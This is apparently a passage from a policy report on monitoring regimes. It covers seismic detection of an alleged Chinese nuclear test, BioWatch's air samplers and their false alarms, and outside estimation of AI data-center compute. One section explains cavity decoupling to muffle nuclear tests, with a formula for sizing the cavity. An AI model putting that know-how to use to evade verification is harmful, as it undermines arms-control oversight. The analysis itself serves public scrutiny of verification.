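### The dispute over June 22, 2020

On February 6, 2026, DiNanno, by then the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told the disarmament conference in Geneva that China had conducted secret nuclear tests, including one on June 22, 2020, and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, replied the same day in a statement (CTBTO, 2026). He said that the network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, roughly 3 percent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and that it had detected nothing resembling a nuclear test on the day of the alleged 2020 test. He added that later, more detailed analysis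 had not changed this finding.

Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 about 450 miles away, at China's Lop Nur test site. Yeaw saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion, a singular explosion," according to Brumfiel (2026), in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. He said China had muffled the explosion, but would not say whether the United States had evidence besides the seismic record. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for new American tests.

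In a second CTBTO statement (2026), Floyd added that the network had detected two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 a.m. Greenwich time. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and the data were not enough to determine their cause with confidence. This is compatible with his first statement, which denied only that anything looked like a nuclear test, but someone who read only that statement would probably have thought the network had recorded nothing.

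Ben Dando, head of seismology and verification at NORSAR in Norway, examined the signal and found that the ratios of different waves were consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from a single station, and Dando thought a natural event was still possible. He told Brumfiel that the evidence could neither confirm nor rule out a nuclear test. If it was a nuclear explosion, he estimated its yield at perhaps tens of tons, or at hundreds of tons and possibly a kiloton if China had set it off in a large cavity.

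Rombach is more inclined to believe the Americans. He thinks a cavity would muffle an explosion by a factor of at least 20 to 40, so he multiplies the State Department's estimate of 10 tons by that range and gets 200 to 400 tons. He thinks the second signal came from the cavity collapsing. That would explain why there were two signals, but both would have to come from the same spot, and the coordinates Floyd published are about 60 kilometers apart. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) points out that both locations are also well over 100 kilometers from the test site. Estimated locations for such faint events can be badly wrong, so neither distance rules out a test, but the 12-second gap between the signals is not enough evidence for a collapse.

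Small events are also common in the region. Kitov reprocessed three days of the network's data with a more sensitive method, which compares new recordings with those of known past events nearby. In an area roughly 750 kilometers on each side, he found 30 probable events, 12 of them on June 22. Most happened at times of day that suggested mining or other industry. Analysts have not yet reviewed these automatic results, but about ten events a day is a lot of background activity for a claim that depends on one faint signal. American officials have made this kind of mistake before. In August 1997 they suspected a Russian test in the Arctic, but seismologists showed that the event was under the sea, more than 100 kilometers from the test site.

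Better data probably exist. Columbia University seismologist Paul Richards argues in the Science article *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* that China's own earthquake network must have recorded the event from much closer. China keeps most of those records from outsiders. As of August 2026, Rombach still considered the public evidence inconclusive.

### How much a very small test matters

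The treaty bans explosions of any size, but the network can reliably verify the ban only down to about 500 tonnes. An explosion of that size in hard rock produces a magnitude of about 4.2, according to the formula for the old Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Kitov found that the network's list of events around western China is fairly complete above magnitude 4.0 and increasingly incomplete below that. Floyd's figure of 500 tonnes therefore seems about right for this region, provided the tester does not try to muffle the explosion.

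A tester can do so with a cavity. Kitov gives a radius of about 20 meters for a one-kiloton bomb. The volume has to grow in proportion to the yield Y, in kilotons, so the radius grows with its cube root:

R ≈ 20 × ∛Y meters

If a cavity makes a bomb look 20 times smaller, a 10-kiloton explosion would look like 500 tonnes. The tester would need a hollow sphere 86 meters across, and would have to remove around 330,000 cubic meters of rock without satellites detecting the work. The 200 to 400 tons that Rombach suggests would need a sphere only 23 to 29 meters across, which would be far easier to dig. Gas could still escape through cracks in hard rock, so thick salt is the safest place to try this. Los Alamos National Laboratory has studied another method, using an earthquake to mask an explosion. It works only if the explosion is so small that only one array can detect it, and if no radioactive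 gas leaks out.

Critics of the treaty conclude that honest countries give up testing while dishonest ones continue at low yields. DiNanno, writing during the Biden administration, argued that arms control agreements fail because violators know nobody will hold them to account. He also argued that a lack of detectable explosions is little indication of how many weapons countries are building. This is true, as China has gone from around 200 warheads to nearly 600 in about seven years.

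Defenders reply that tests small enough to hide aren't worth much. Their value depends on the yield and on who is testing. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* lists what experts think a country can gain from tests in each yield range. An experiment that barely starts a chain reaction helps mainly with safety and with checking computer codes and some simple designs. Between 100 tons and 1 kiloton, a country could work on improved designs and proof-test compact weapons. The network can't reliably detect tests in about the lower half of that range, measured in tons, even when they aren't conducted in a cavity.

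The defense is strongest for countries without nuclear weapons. Floyd told Good Morning America that a country can't develop a bomb without a test, and that the whole world would find out about the test. A country testing for the first time would have trouble keeping the explosion small, since it could not predict the yield with much confidence. The defense is weaker for experienced nuclear powers, and may be weakest for China. China has conducted only 45 tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States, so it has more to learn from each new one.

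Even uncertain detection can deter a test, however. A government planning a 300-ton test has to consider that the cavity may not muffle the explosion well, that gas may leak, or that another country's sensors may be better than the CTBTO's, which Rombach says is often the case. If the American accusation is true, these risks did not stop China, though they may have kept the test small. Inspections would add another risk. The United States and China could both help make them possible by ratifying the treaty, which neither has done.

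### Who pays and who sees the data

From 1997 through 2025 the CTBTO's budgets totaled about $3.1 billion. Installing and upgrading stations took $558 million, or 18 percent, and most of the rest went to running the system and the organization around it. The 2026 budget is $139 million, the same as in 2025. DiNanno, who calls the organization a waste of American money, says one B-21 bomber costs $700 million, which is more than the CTBTO spent on installing and upgrading stations over the whole period.

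The network is also getting old. In 2025 the CTBTO worked on 62 projects to replace equipment at certified stations, and made 18 urgent purchases for stations that had failed or were close to failing. Host countries have to pay for the auxiliary seismic stations themselves, and many poorer countries find this hard. The European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan have helped some of them.

Each signatory owes a fixed share, and DiNanno puts the American share at $29 million a year. At the end of 2025 the organization had collected about 84 percent of that year's dues, compared with about 95 percent a year earlier, which left it roughly $22 million short. CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) lists 95 countries that had paid for the year in full by August 23, 2026, and 27 that had paid in part. Egypt and Israel, which have never ratified the treaty, had paid in full, China and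 Russia had paid in part, and the United States was on neither list. The United States has been in arrears before, and in 2007 Kimball complained that this would delay the remaining stations. In August 2026 the EU said it was worried about the frozen budget and urged countries to pay what they owed, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

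In exchange for their dues, all signatories can get the data, including the raw recordings in near real time. A country needs its own experts and software to use the data, so the CTBTO provides training and equipment. Outside researchers can apply for free access to selected data, and 60 of them in 13 countries had it at the end of 2025. This sharing matters when one government accuses another. The 2020 signal came from a station whose data go to everyone, so NORSAR could check Yeaw's claim itself.

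The network's weakness is that a host country can interrupt the data from its stations. The State Department complained in 2020 that China frequently blocked data from its stations. A Russian station shut down in 2019 after a nuclear-powered missile failed in a test, and DiNanno suspects that Russia wanted to hide the fallout. Other stations can partly fill such gaps for a seismic event, because many of them record it. They can do so less easily for a small radioactive cloud, which may pass over only one station.

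Most members have no nuclear weapons and little reason to fear a secret test, so the network's other uses help to justify their dues. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, the member states agreed to let the CTBTO send data directly to tsunami warning centers. Cuba and Peru signed agreements to receive it in 2025, bringing the total to 22 countries. At a treaty meeting covered by Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*, Germany argued that early warning of earthquakes, eruptions and tsunamis benefits even countries that have not signed the treaty. Such warnings give a country like Peru a reason to pay every year, even if nobody tests a bomb. Speeches like Germany's don't prove that tsunami warning brings in money, though, and it hasn't persuaded the United States, which has its own seismic network, to pay on time.

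In late 2025 both the United States and Russia threatened to resume nuclear testing, and in August 2026 the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned that this could start an arms race (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). The network would detect a full-size test by either country within minutes, but neither government would have much reason to hide one.

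## BioWatch: air samplers against biological attack

BioWatch is a network of air samplers that the United States has run since 2003 to detect a biological attack on a large city. Like the planes that found debris from the first Soviet bomb, it traps particles on filters for laboratories to analyze. But BioWatch has never had a real event to detect, and experts still disagree about whether it would detect one.

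The government built BioWatch in a hurry after anthrax spores sent through the mail infected 22 people and killed five in 2001. President George W. Bush announced the program in January 2003, and within 80 days the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had samplers in 20 metropolitan areas. These dates come from *Biosurveillance* (2015), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal programs for Congress. DHS moved this quickly by adapting equipment from other air monitoring programs, and it expanded the network to more than 30 areas in 2005. The designers were preparing for a different kind of attack, in which a cloud of germs is released into a city's air, so in that sense they built the network before it was needed.

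### From filter to alert

About 600 samplers, most of them outdoors, draw air through filters. Once a day, workers collect the filters and take them to a public health laboratory. Staff there use the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies chosen stretches of DNA until there is enough to detect. They run one test for each of the five germs on the program's list. If a test is positive, they look for other stretches of that germ's DNA and declare an alert if they find those too.

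Sampling takes up to 24 hours, transport up to 4 and laboratory work up to 8. An alert therefore comes 12 to 36 hours after a sampler catches the agent, depending mostly on how much of the sampling period remains.

The alert shows only that the agent's DNA, or something very like it, was in the air. A local committee of health officials and emergency responders decides whether it means danger. They may order more laboratory work and check for known threats. They usually hold a national conference call within an hour or two of their local one.

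### 149 alerts and no attacks

From 2003 through 2014, BioWatch raised 149 alerts, and none came from an attack or a threat to public health. The tests for two of the agents produced all of them. Most came from the test for the bacterium that causes tularemia, or rabbit fever. That bacterium has a harmless relative in the environment. Scientists had no reason to find out how common the relative was before BioWatch, so they learned about its background levels from the program's false alarms.

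The laboratory tests rarely produced false alerts. If 600 samplers had each produced a filter a day for 12 years, there would have been about 2.6 million filters, with one false alert for every 17,600. The true number of filters is somewhat lower because the network started smaller. Even at that rate, there was about one false alert a month somewhere in the country, and every alert was false because there were no attacks to detect.

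Health officials disregarded the false alarms, sometimes after hours of deliberation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015). DHS officials objected to the term "false positives" because the system had detected something real, even if it was harmless. Scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the term anyway. DHS was right that the system had detected something, but the laboratories had misidentified it, and health officials need a correct identification to decide whether to hand out antibiotics.

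In 2011 and 2012 the program adopted new tests, including one designed to distinguish the tularemia bacterium from its harmless relatives. The last of these changes came in December 2012, and there were no alerts from then through 2014. GAO thought this was consistent with the new tests working but did not treat it as proof, since the number of alerts had varied a lot from year to year before the changes.

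The program had also tightened its rule for calling a test positive. PCR copies DNA in rounds, and laboratories limit how many rounds they run. A lower limit reduces false alarms but makes laboratories more likely to miss a faint trace. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded that such a system will always need adjusting because bacteria keep evolving and new look-alikes appear.

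### How small an attack it could detect

DHS told GAO that BioWatch could detect a "catastrophic" attack, meaning one that makes at least 10,000 people ill. GAO found no good evidence for this. After 12 years, DHS had not worked out how sensitive a sampler had to be to detect an attack of that size, so it had no standard to judge its test results against.

According to GAO, the National Academies' *BioWatch and Public Health Surveillance*, a 2011 review, found that the rushed start left too little time for testing. DHS later commissioned more tests, but nobody can release a dangerous germ over a city to see whether the samplers detect it, and no indoor chamber was suitable for testing the whole system with live agents. The Army was building one at its Dugway test site in Utah. The only test that measured the whole system's sensitivity, in 2013, used killed versions of four of the five agents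 in a chamber without the smoke and dust of city air. An outdoor trial showed that the equipment could detect a harmless stand-in for one agent, but the testers did not vary the concentration in a way that would show the smallest amount it could detect.

DHS relied on computer models to estimate a citywide network's performance from that of a single sampler. One set of studies, led by Sandia National Laboratories, simulated hypothetical networks with samplers in the best possible places and drew no conclusions about the real network. Another set, used to choose sites for real samplers, covered only one of the five agents and took its sensitivity figure from a 2004 test of a somewhat different system.

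The site studies also used a generous measure of success, the "fraction of population protected". Roughly, it is

F = Σ(nᵢ × dᵢ) / Σnᵢ

where nᵢ is the number of people infected in simulated attack i, and dᵢ is 1 if the network detects that attack and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one attack infects 200,000 people and nine others infect 20,000 each. A network that detects only the largest scores 200,000 / 380,000, or 53 percent, although it has missed nine catastrophic attacks out of ten. DHS preferred this measure because the program exists to protect public health, and it is reasonable to care more about larger attacks. But it doesn't answer the question DHS had set itself, which was how often the network would detect an attack that makes 10,000 people ill.

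None of this shows that BioWatch would miss a large attack. DHS may be right about what the network can do, but in 2015 the department could not demonstrate those capabilities.

### Failed replacements and the current budget

DHS began working on an automatic version in 2003, the year BioWatch started. Each unit would collect air, test it and send the result over a network every four to six hours. During a trial deployment in New York in 2008, the system crashed repeatedly. In 2010 and 2011 DHS tested two candidates, one of which failed to meet requirements and dropped out. DHS canceled the project in April 2014, after poor test results and an analysis that, as DHS read it, did not justify the cost.

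DHS had argued that automation would save money. It estimated that the existing system cost about $85 million a year with one test a day, and that an automatic system would cost $96 million with six to eight tests a day, not counting the purchase of the machines. By these estimates, the automatic system was cheaper only than a manual system with three tests a day, which DHS was not running and which would have cost $205 million.

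GAO recommended in 2015 that DHS establish what BioWatch could do before upgrading it, and DHS generally agreed. In December 2018, DHS installed the first device of another replacement, BioDetection 21. An assistant secretary hoped to deploy as many as 9,000 of the devices and replace BioWatch within a couple of years. The Los Angeles Times (2019) found that the new technology also had severe shortcomings. DHS later paused the program pending a capabilities assessment (Defense Daily, *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold*).

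BioWatch has outlasted both replacements. By 2015 it had cost about $1 billion, according to a Los Angeles Times story quoted by OODA Loop. If spending has stayed near the 2015 level of $87 million a year, the total is now approaching $2 billion. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed closing the DHS office that ran the program and dividing its work among other agencies. Congress broke up the office in its 2026 budget act, passed that April, and moved an $84 million "Biological Support Program" to FEMA, the disaster agency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis*. This is probably BioWatch's main funding, since the amount is close to the program's 2015 cost. The administration's 2027 request would keep BioWatch but move it to the cybersecurity agency, according to HSToday's *Trump FY2027 Budget Proposes Record Homeland Security Boost, $1.5T Defense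 Spending Surge*.

In *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?*, Mauroni (2026) writes that BioWatch survives despite its many critics because nobody wanted to shut down a system that might one day identify an attack on a major city. "Then where would the blame fall?" he asks. He also says that Congress deliberately held DHS back from improving its capabilities.

### What an early alert is worth

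The best argument for BioWatch is that it can detect an attack before people get sick. If an agent takes a week to cause symptoms, an alert after 36 hours leaves more than five days to hand out medicine before the first symptoms. This also weakens the case for the expensive replacements. In Sandia's models, detecting such a slow agent in 4 hours led to outcomes similar to those from detecting it in 36 hours.

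An alert saves lives only if a city can act on it. GAO cites a 2005 model by Wein and Craft in which detecting an attack in two days and taking ten days to distribute medicine led to more deaths than detecting it in five days and distributing medicine in two. A city that paid for faster sensors by cutting its distribution plans could end up worse off.

BioWatch's supporters can answer that the program also helps with the response to an attack. It brings health officials and emergency responders together in local committees, involves public laboratories in daily testing, and runs exercises. These benefits are real but hard to measure. GAO could not tell whether the exercises made responses faster, and in some exercise summaries more than half the participating areas said they still needed guidance on what to do after an alert.

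A rough formula shows why the argument is so hard to settle:

cost per life saved = C / (p × d × L)

Here C is the yearly cost, p is the chance of a large attack in a given year, d is the chance that BioWatch detects it, and L is the number of lives that the earlier response saves. If C is $85 million and we guess that p is 1 percent, d is 50 percent and L is 1,000, each life saved costs $17 million. If p is 0.1 percent and d is 10 percent instead, each life saved costs $850 million. The public evidence doesn't rule out either set of guesses.

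Ordinary disease surveillance would also help against natural outbreaks, so critics might prefer to spend the money there. But the National Academies point out that its performance in a biological attack is also known only from simulations.

### A fixed list of threats

BioWatch tests only for the agents on its list, so any other germ could pass through the filters without raising an alert. In 2021 DHS's inspector general reported that the program could not detect several known possible threats and had no equipment in more than half the country, according to Axios' *DHS IG finds holes in U.S. bioterrorism detection system* (2021). The limited geographic coverage is partly deliberate, since the program was meant for large cities. The missing agents are a more serious problem because an attacker can choose one that BioWatch doesn't test for.

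Adding agents to the list would help, but each new test would also add false alarms by reacting to natural look-alikes of its agent. A short list is still useful if it covers the agents best suited to a mass attack, because an attacker who avoids them has to use a worse weapon. But DHS chose the agents with the help of a risk assessment whose methods the National Academies had criticized.

DHS now says that this approach is no longer enough, because people can design biological threats by computer and a search for known DNA sequences might not recognize them. In November 2026 it named eight finalists in a prize contest worth nearly $1 million for algorithms that search all the genetic material in a sample for known and unknown threats (Newsroom America's *DHS S&T Names Eight Finalists in $1 Million* (2026)). Such algorithms could close the gap in the list, but they would probably make identification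 harder. BioWatch struggled for years with the harmless relatives of one bacterium, and city air contains many uncataloged organisms.

### Judging a network that has had nothing to detect

By the end of August 1949, the American debris network had raised 111 alerts, none of them caused by a foreign bomb. An auditor with only that record would have judged it about as harshly as GAO judged BioWatch. People remember the debris network as a success because, a few days later, one of its planes collected debris from a Soviet bomb. If the Soviets had waited until 1953, as the CIA expected, the network might have lost most of its funding first, and few people would remember it. Histories of monitoring tend to cover networks that had something to detect and detected it, which makes building one early look like a safer investment than it is.

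A fairer comparison uses what people could have known before the event. By that standard, the debris network still had a much stronger basis than BioWatch, because its planners had tried their filters on three real explosions at Eniwetok. Its signature was also more distinctive, since chemists could tell bomb debris from natural radioactivity and reactor leaks. And any Soviet atomic bomb would have produced fission products, whereas a biological attacker can choose an agent that BioWatch doesn't test for.

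BioWatch also provides less evidence than the 1949 samples did. Several laboratories analyzed those samples independently, and the chemists could estimate the date of the explosion. BioWatch's laboratories destroy the filter when they test it, which leaves nothing for the FBI. Each filter also collects for 24 hours, so it can't show when a release took place. *Saving Sisyphus* (2021), a report by the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, raises both problems in an imagined attack on several cities.

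DHS can't repeat the Eniwetok trials with live germs, but it could run more realistic tests than it has. In 2004 a National Research Council committee recommended testing such systems outdoors with killed relatives of the dangerous germs, which are safe to release and behave much like them. DHS said it had based its testing on the committee's advice, but GAO found that the main sensitivity test had not used killed relatives.

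## Watching AI data centers from outside

An observer with no access to an AI company can locate many large data centers and estimate roughly how many chips they hold from satellite images, permits, electricity connections and chip makers' accounts. It is much harder to learn what the chips are doing or how capable the resulting models are.

The research group Epoch AI has published a database of AI data centers since November 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the database's coverage at 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. The database started late compared with the search for Soviet bombs, because companies had already been training frontier models for years.

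### Finding the buildings

Epoch usually begins with a news story, a company announcement or a post on social media. For example, it learned of new Amazon data centers in Mississippi from a New York Times article. Its analysts searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land, found large buildings, and recognized them as Amazon's because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana. They also find sites by accident. While looking for a Meta data center in Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites.

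From above, a modern AI data center looks much like a warehouse, except that it has cooling units with fans on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup diesel generators beside the building, and a substation that connects the site to the grid.

Satellite images can contradict what companies announce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives an example from Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 the developer announced that the data center's steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. In Memphis, Tennessee, xAI (now SpaceXAI) had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data center, but aerial photographs showed 35 there in April 2025. The company began removing the extra turbines after public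 complaints.

In both cases, people already knew where to look. FAS doubts that analysts could reliably find even very large data centers from images alone, because the buildings can look ordinary. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, are more optimistic about large sites. They cite a program that recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all those below. A 10-megawatt site holds about 10,000 H100s, the 2022 Nvidia chip that has become the usual unit for comparing AI hardware. Smaller sites resemble other commercial buildings, so 10 megawatts is roughly the detection threshold for satellites. This figure comes from a single public study. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites, and a developer trying to hide might manage to conceal a larger one.

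Ordinary images show cooling equipment but not whether it is running, which infrared satellites can help determine. HotSat-2, which SatVu launched in March 2026, can make out details 3.5 meters across, and UP42's catalog page *SatVu* shows the satellite's image of a data center in Abilene, Texas. But heat shows only that a site is busy, not whether it is being used for AI. SatVu (2025) released an earlier thermal image to demonstrate how much it could reveal about a working data center, and that site belonged to a bitcoin mining company.

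### Power connections and permits

The cooling equipment has to carry away the chips' heat, so its size indicates how much power they can use. Epoch studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and built a model that predicts a unit's capacity from visible features such as the number and width of its fans. Then

IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

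IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment. The overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The towers' water flow, as stated in a permit for the building, converts to about 212 megawatts.

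Permits can also help estimate a data center's peak power. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so American data centers normally need an air quality permit that lists them, and the generators' total capacity often matches the site's peak power. This estimate is becoming less reliable because the largest new sites increasingly have less backup than they would need at full power. In many other countries, the permits aren't online.

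Satellites can also pick up the power lines that feed a large site. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, note that aluminum smelters have similar lines because they use about as much electricity. Under their proposed treaty, inspectors might have to visit every smelter to make sure nobody has turned it into a data center.

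Epoch compares as many of these sources as it can. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, six estimates of the total power per building range from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147. It expects about 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site listed at 1,000 megawatts of IT power probably has between 700 and 1,400. The error could be larger for unfamiliar designs, because Epoch tuned its model on some of the cases it used to measure the error and knew the true cooling capacity in only two of them. The model once gave 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because analysts had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling equipment to count from above.

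*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) lists Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest in the database in November 2026, with 1,037 megawatts. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 followed with 946 megawatts, and Stargate Abilene with 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The gaps between these sites are smaller than Epoch's margin of error, so the true order could be different. A Microsoft site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

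### Counting chips

Another approach is to count chips as manufacturers sell them. This is easier than it sounds because very few companies can make advanced chips, and one, TSMC of Taiwan, makes nearly all of them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales starts from the revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter, divides it among chip models, and then calculates

chips sold = revenue from a model / average price of that model

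Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 3 million chips of its newest generation, Blackwell, outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's estimate was 2.54 million, about 15 percent lower. Epoch AI is less sure of its estimates for other manufacturers, and least sure of those for Amazon.

Finding out where the chips go is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. Some of the rest belong to Chinese companies or smaller firms, but hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions, have no known owner.

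Smuggling accounts for some of the gaps. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. Epoch made the estimate in two ways, one based on indictments and news investigations about missing chips, and the other on the number of black-market sellers in China and how much each sold. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Customs records provide another clue, because China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

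A Chinese company can also rent foreign chips abroad instead of importing them. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, the White House has claimed that Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips rented in Thailand. IFP considered Kimi K3 the best Chinese model at the time of writing. If the claim is true, even a perfect map of the data centers in China would not have covered that training run.

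### From megawatts to a training run

An observer who knows a site's power can estimate the largest training run it could support. The amount of compute, C, measured in arithmetic operations, is

C = (P / p) × s × u × t

Here P is the site's IT power, p is the power each chip needs, s is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, u is the share of that speed it achieves in practice, and t is the length of the run in seconds.

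Suppose Colossus 2 contained only H100s. Its IT power is 946 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each, and Epoch adds 14 percent for other computing equipment. That makes 1.48 kilowatts per chip, so there is room for about 640,000 chips. Each can do 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 8-bit format that Epoch believes most frontier training runs use. The other two numbers here are assumptions, that the chips achieve 40 percent of peak speed and that the run lasts 90 days (7.8 million seconds):

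C ≈ 640,000 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 4 × 10²⁷ operations

For comparison, two proposals for international agreements would prohibit training runs above 10²⁷.

But Colossus 2 must have newer chips than that. A Huawei site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, which implies about 1.2 million for Colossus 2. With that figure, the same calculation gives about 7 × 10²⁷. The table adds the Google site from Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) and shows how much the power needed per unit of compute varies.

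| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | Power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | About 1.2 million | About 800 watts |
| Google Omaha | 237 MW | 199,000 | About 1,200 watts |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | About 2,100 watts |

A megawatt at Colossus 2 provides about 2.6 times as much compute as a megawatt at Horinger, so a site's power alone doesn't determine its compute. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the type or number of chips. Epoch infers the chips from what each company was buying shortly before the site opened. This is sensible, but the estimate then depends on more than the image. Operators can also replace the chips. Epoch expects computing capacity at Omaha to grow 4.5-fold by late 2028 while its power grows only 1.7-fold.

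The errors multiply. Suppose the estimate of power could be off by a factor of 1.4, compute per watt by 1.5, the share of peak speed by 1.5 and the length of the run by 2. Only the first figure is Epoch's, and the others are guesses. If all four errors went in the same direction, the result would be off by a factor of 6.3. If they are independent, their logarithms add as squares:

exp(√(ln²1.4 + ln²1.5 + ln²1.5 + ln²2)) ≈ 2.6

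The estimate of 7 × 10²⁷ then becomes a range from about 3 × 10²⁷ to 2 × 10²⁸.

Whatever the right figure is, it is an upper limit on one 90-day run, because the formula assumes the run uses the whole site. In practice, a site may run many jobs for several users, and it does not always run at full power. A developer could also exceed the limit by training for longer or linking several sites.

### One building, several uses

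Training AI models and serving customers look alike from outside because a data center's owner builds the cooling and power supply for the most heat the chips can produce, whatever they are calculating. Automated research may be the hardest use to recognize because it combines the other two. AI models propose experiments and write code, which looks like serving customers, and then run the experiments, many of which are small training runs.

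Power use over time differs somewhat between training and serving customers. IFP explains that training tends to use more power, with large peaks when thousands of chips work in step, while serving customers tends to produce a steadier load. A meter inside the data center could record this difference if the operator agreed to it, but a satellite that takes occasional pictures can't.

An outsider may not know which company is using a site. Epoch AI marks Google DeepMind's use of the Omaha site as "speculative". Colossus 1 belongs to SpaceXAI, but Epoch lists its user as Anthropic, a competitor.

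### From compute to capability

Even an exact figure for compute would not show how capable a company's models are. Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold per year. Satellites can observe that growth. But according to IFP, developers may also be getting at least ten times as much out of each unit of training compute every year, through better algorithms, better data and improvements to the later stages of training. If so, efficiency, which nobody can see from outside, is growing faster than capacity. A site that looked unchanged for six months could, with the same chips and training time, train a model that would have needed about three times as much compute at the start of that period. The tenfold figure is rough, but even a threefold annual gain would nearly match the growth in computing capacity.

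The later stages can also be fairly small. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would ban full training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of an existing model above 10²³. At 40 percent of peak speed, 1,000 H100s could reach the lower limit in about a day and a half. A site of that size is well below the satellites' detection threshold.

Capabilities can also improve without further training. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) collects examples. Some gains come from letting a model do more computation when it answers a question. In 2025 researchers had a small open model, Qwen3-4B, repeatedly combine and refine its own answers, and it performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally better model from Google, on several prominent tests by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. Other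 gains come from the software around a model. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, found a previously unknown software vulnerability. In fall 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate hacking system around Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. *Position* also cites a finding that the right data set can improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute.

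These are selected successes, and a small model that catches up with a large one on some tests is not its equal in general. Goemans and colleagues accept that the underlying model may still matter most. Compute also limits how many experiments a company can run and how many AI researchers it can keep working at once, so a company with very few chips is unlikely to be far ahead. But among companies with plenty of compute, the amount each has is a poor indicator of which is ahead. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China but is only about eight months ahead in capability. One reason is that Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones, which takes little compute.

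### Tracking compute like fissile material

In August 2026 IFP proposed that American intelligence agencies track where foreign competitors have large amounts of compute and how they use it, much as the agencies already track fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that bombs need. The agencies would combine satellite and infrared images with intercepted communications, human sources and records of chip sales. The Commerce Department would also keep a registry of AI chips. IFP argues for starting now because an agreement between countries is worth little if one of them has large undeclared data centers, and because governments may want an agreement before anyone has finished developing devices that could verify what declared sites are doing.

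AI chips are comparable to fissile material in some ways, since both are hard to produce and only a few suppliers make them. American analysts estimated Soviet plutonium production from krypton-85 in the air, which gave them a fair idea of how many bombs the Soviets could build, because the amount of plutonium needed for one bomb changes slowly. But the compute needed for a given AI capability may fall tenfold in a year, so an accurate count of China's chips would go out of date as a measure of danger even if China never acquired another one.

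Little is publicly known about what the agencies already do. In 2025, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expressed "hope that the U.S. secretly maintains a credible estimate". American officials have publicly estimated how many AI chips Huawei can make, so the U.S. government tracks China's computing capacity at least to some extent. Private groups publish more. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) identified projected Chinese computing capacity of about seven times Beijing's target for 2025.

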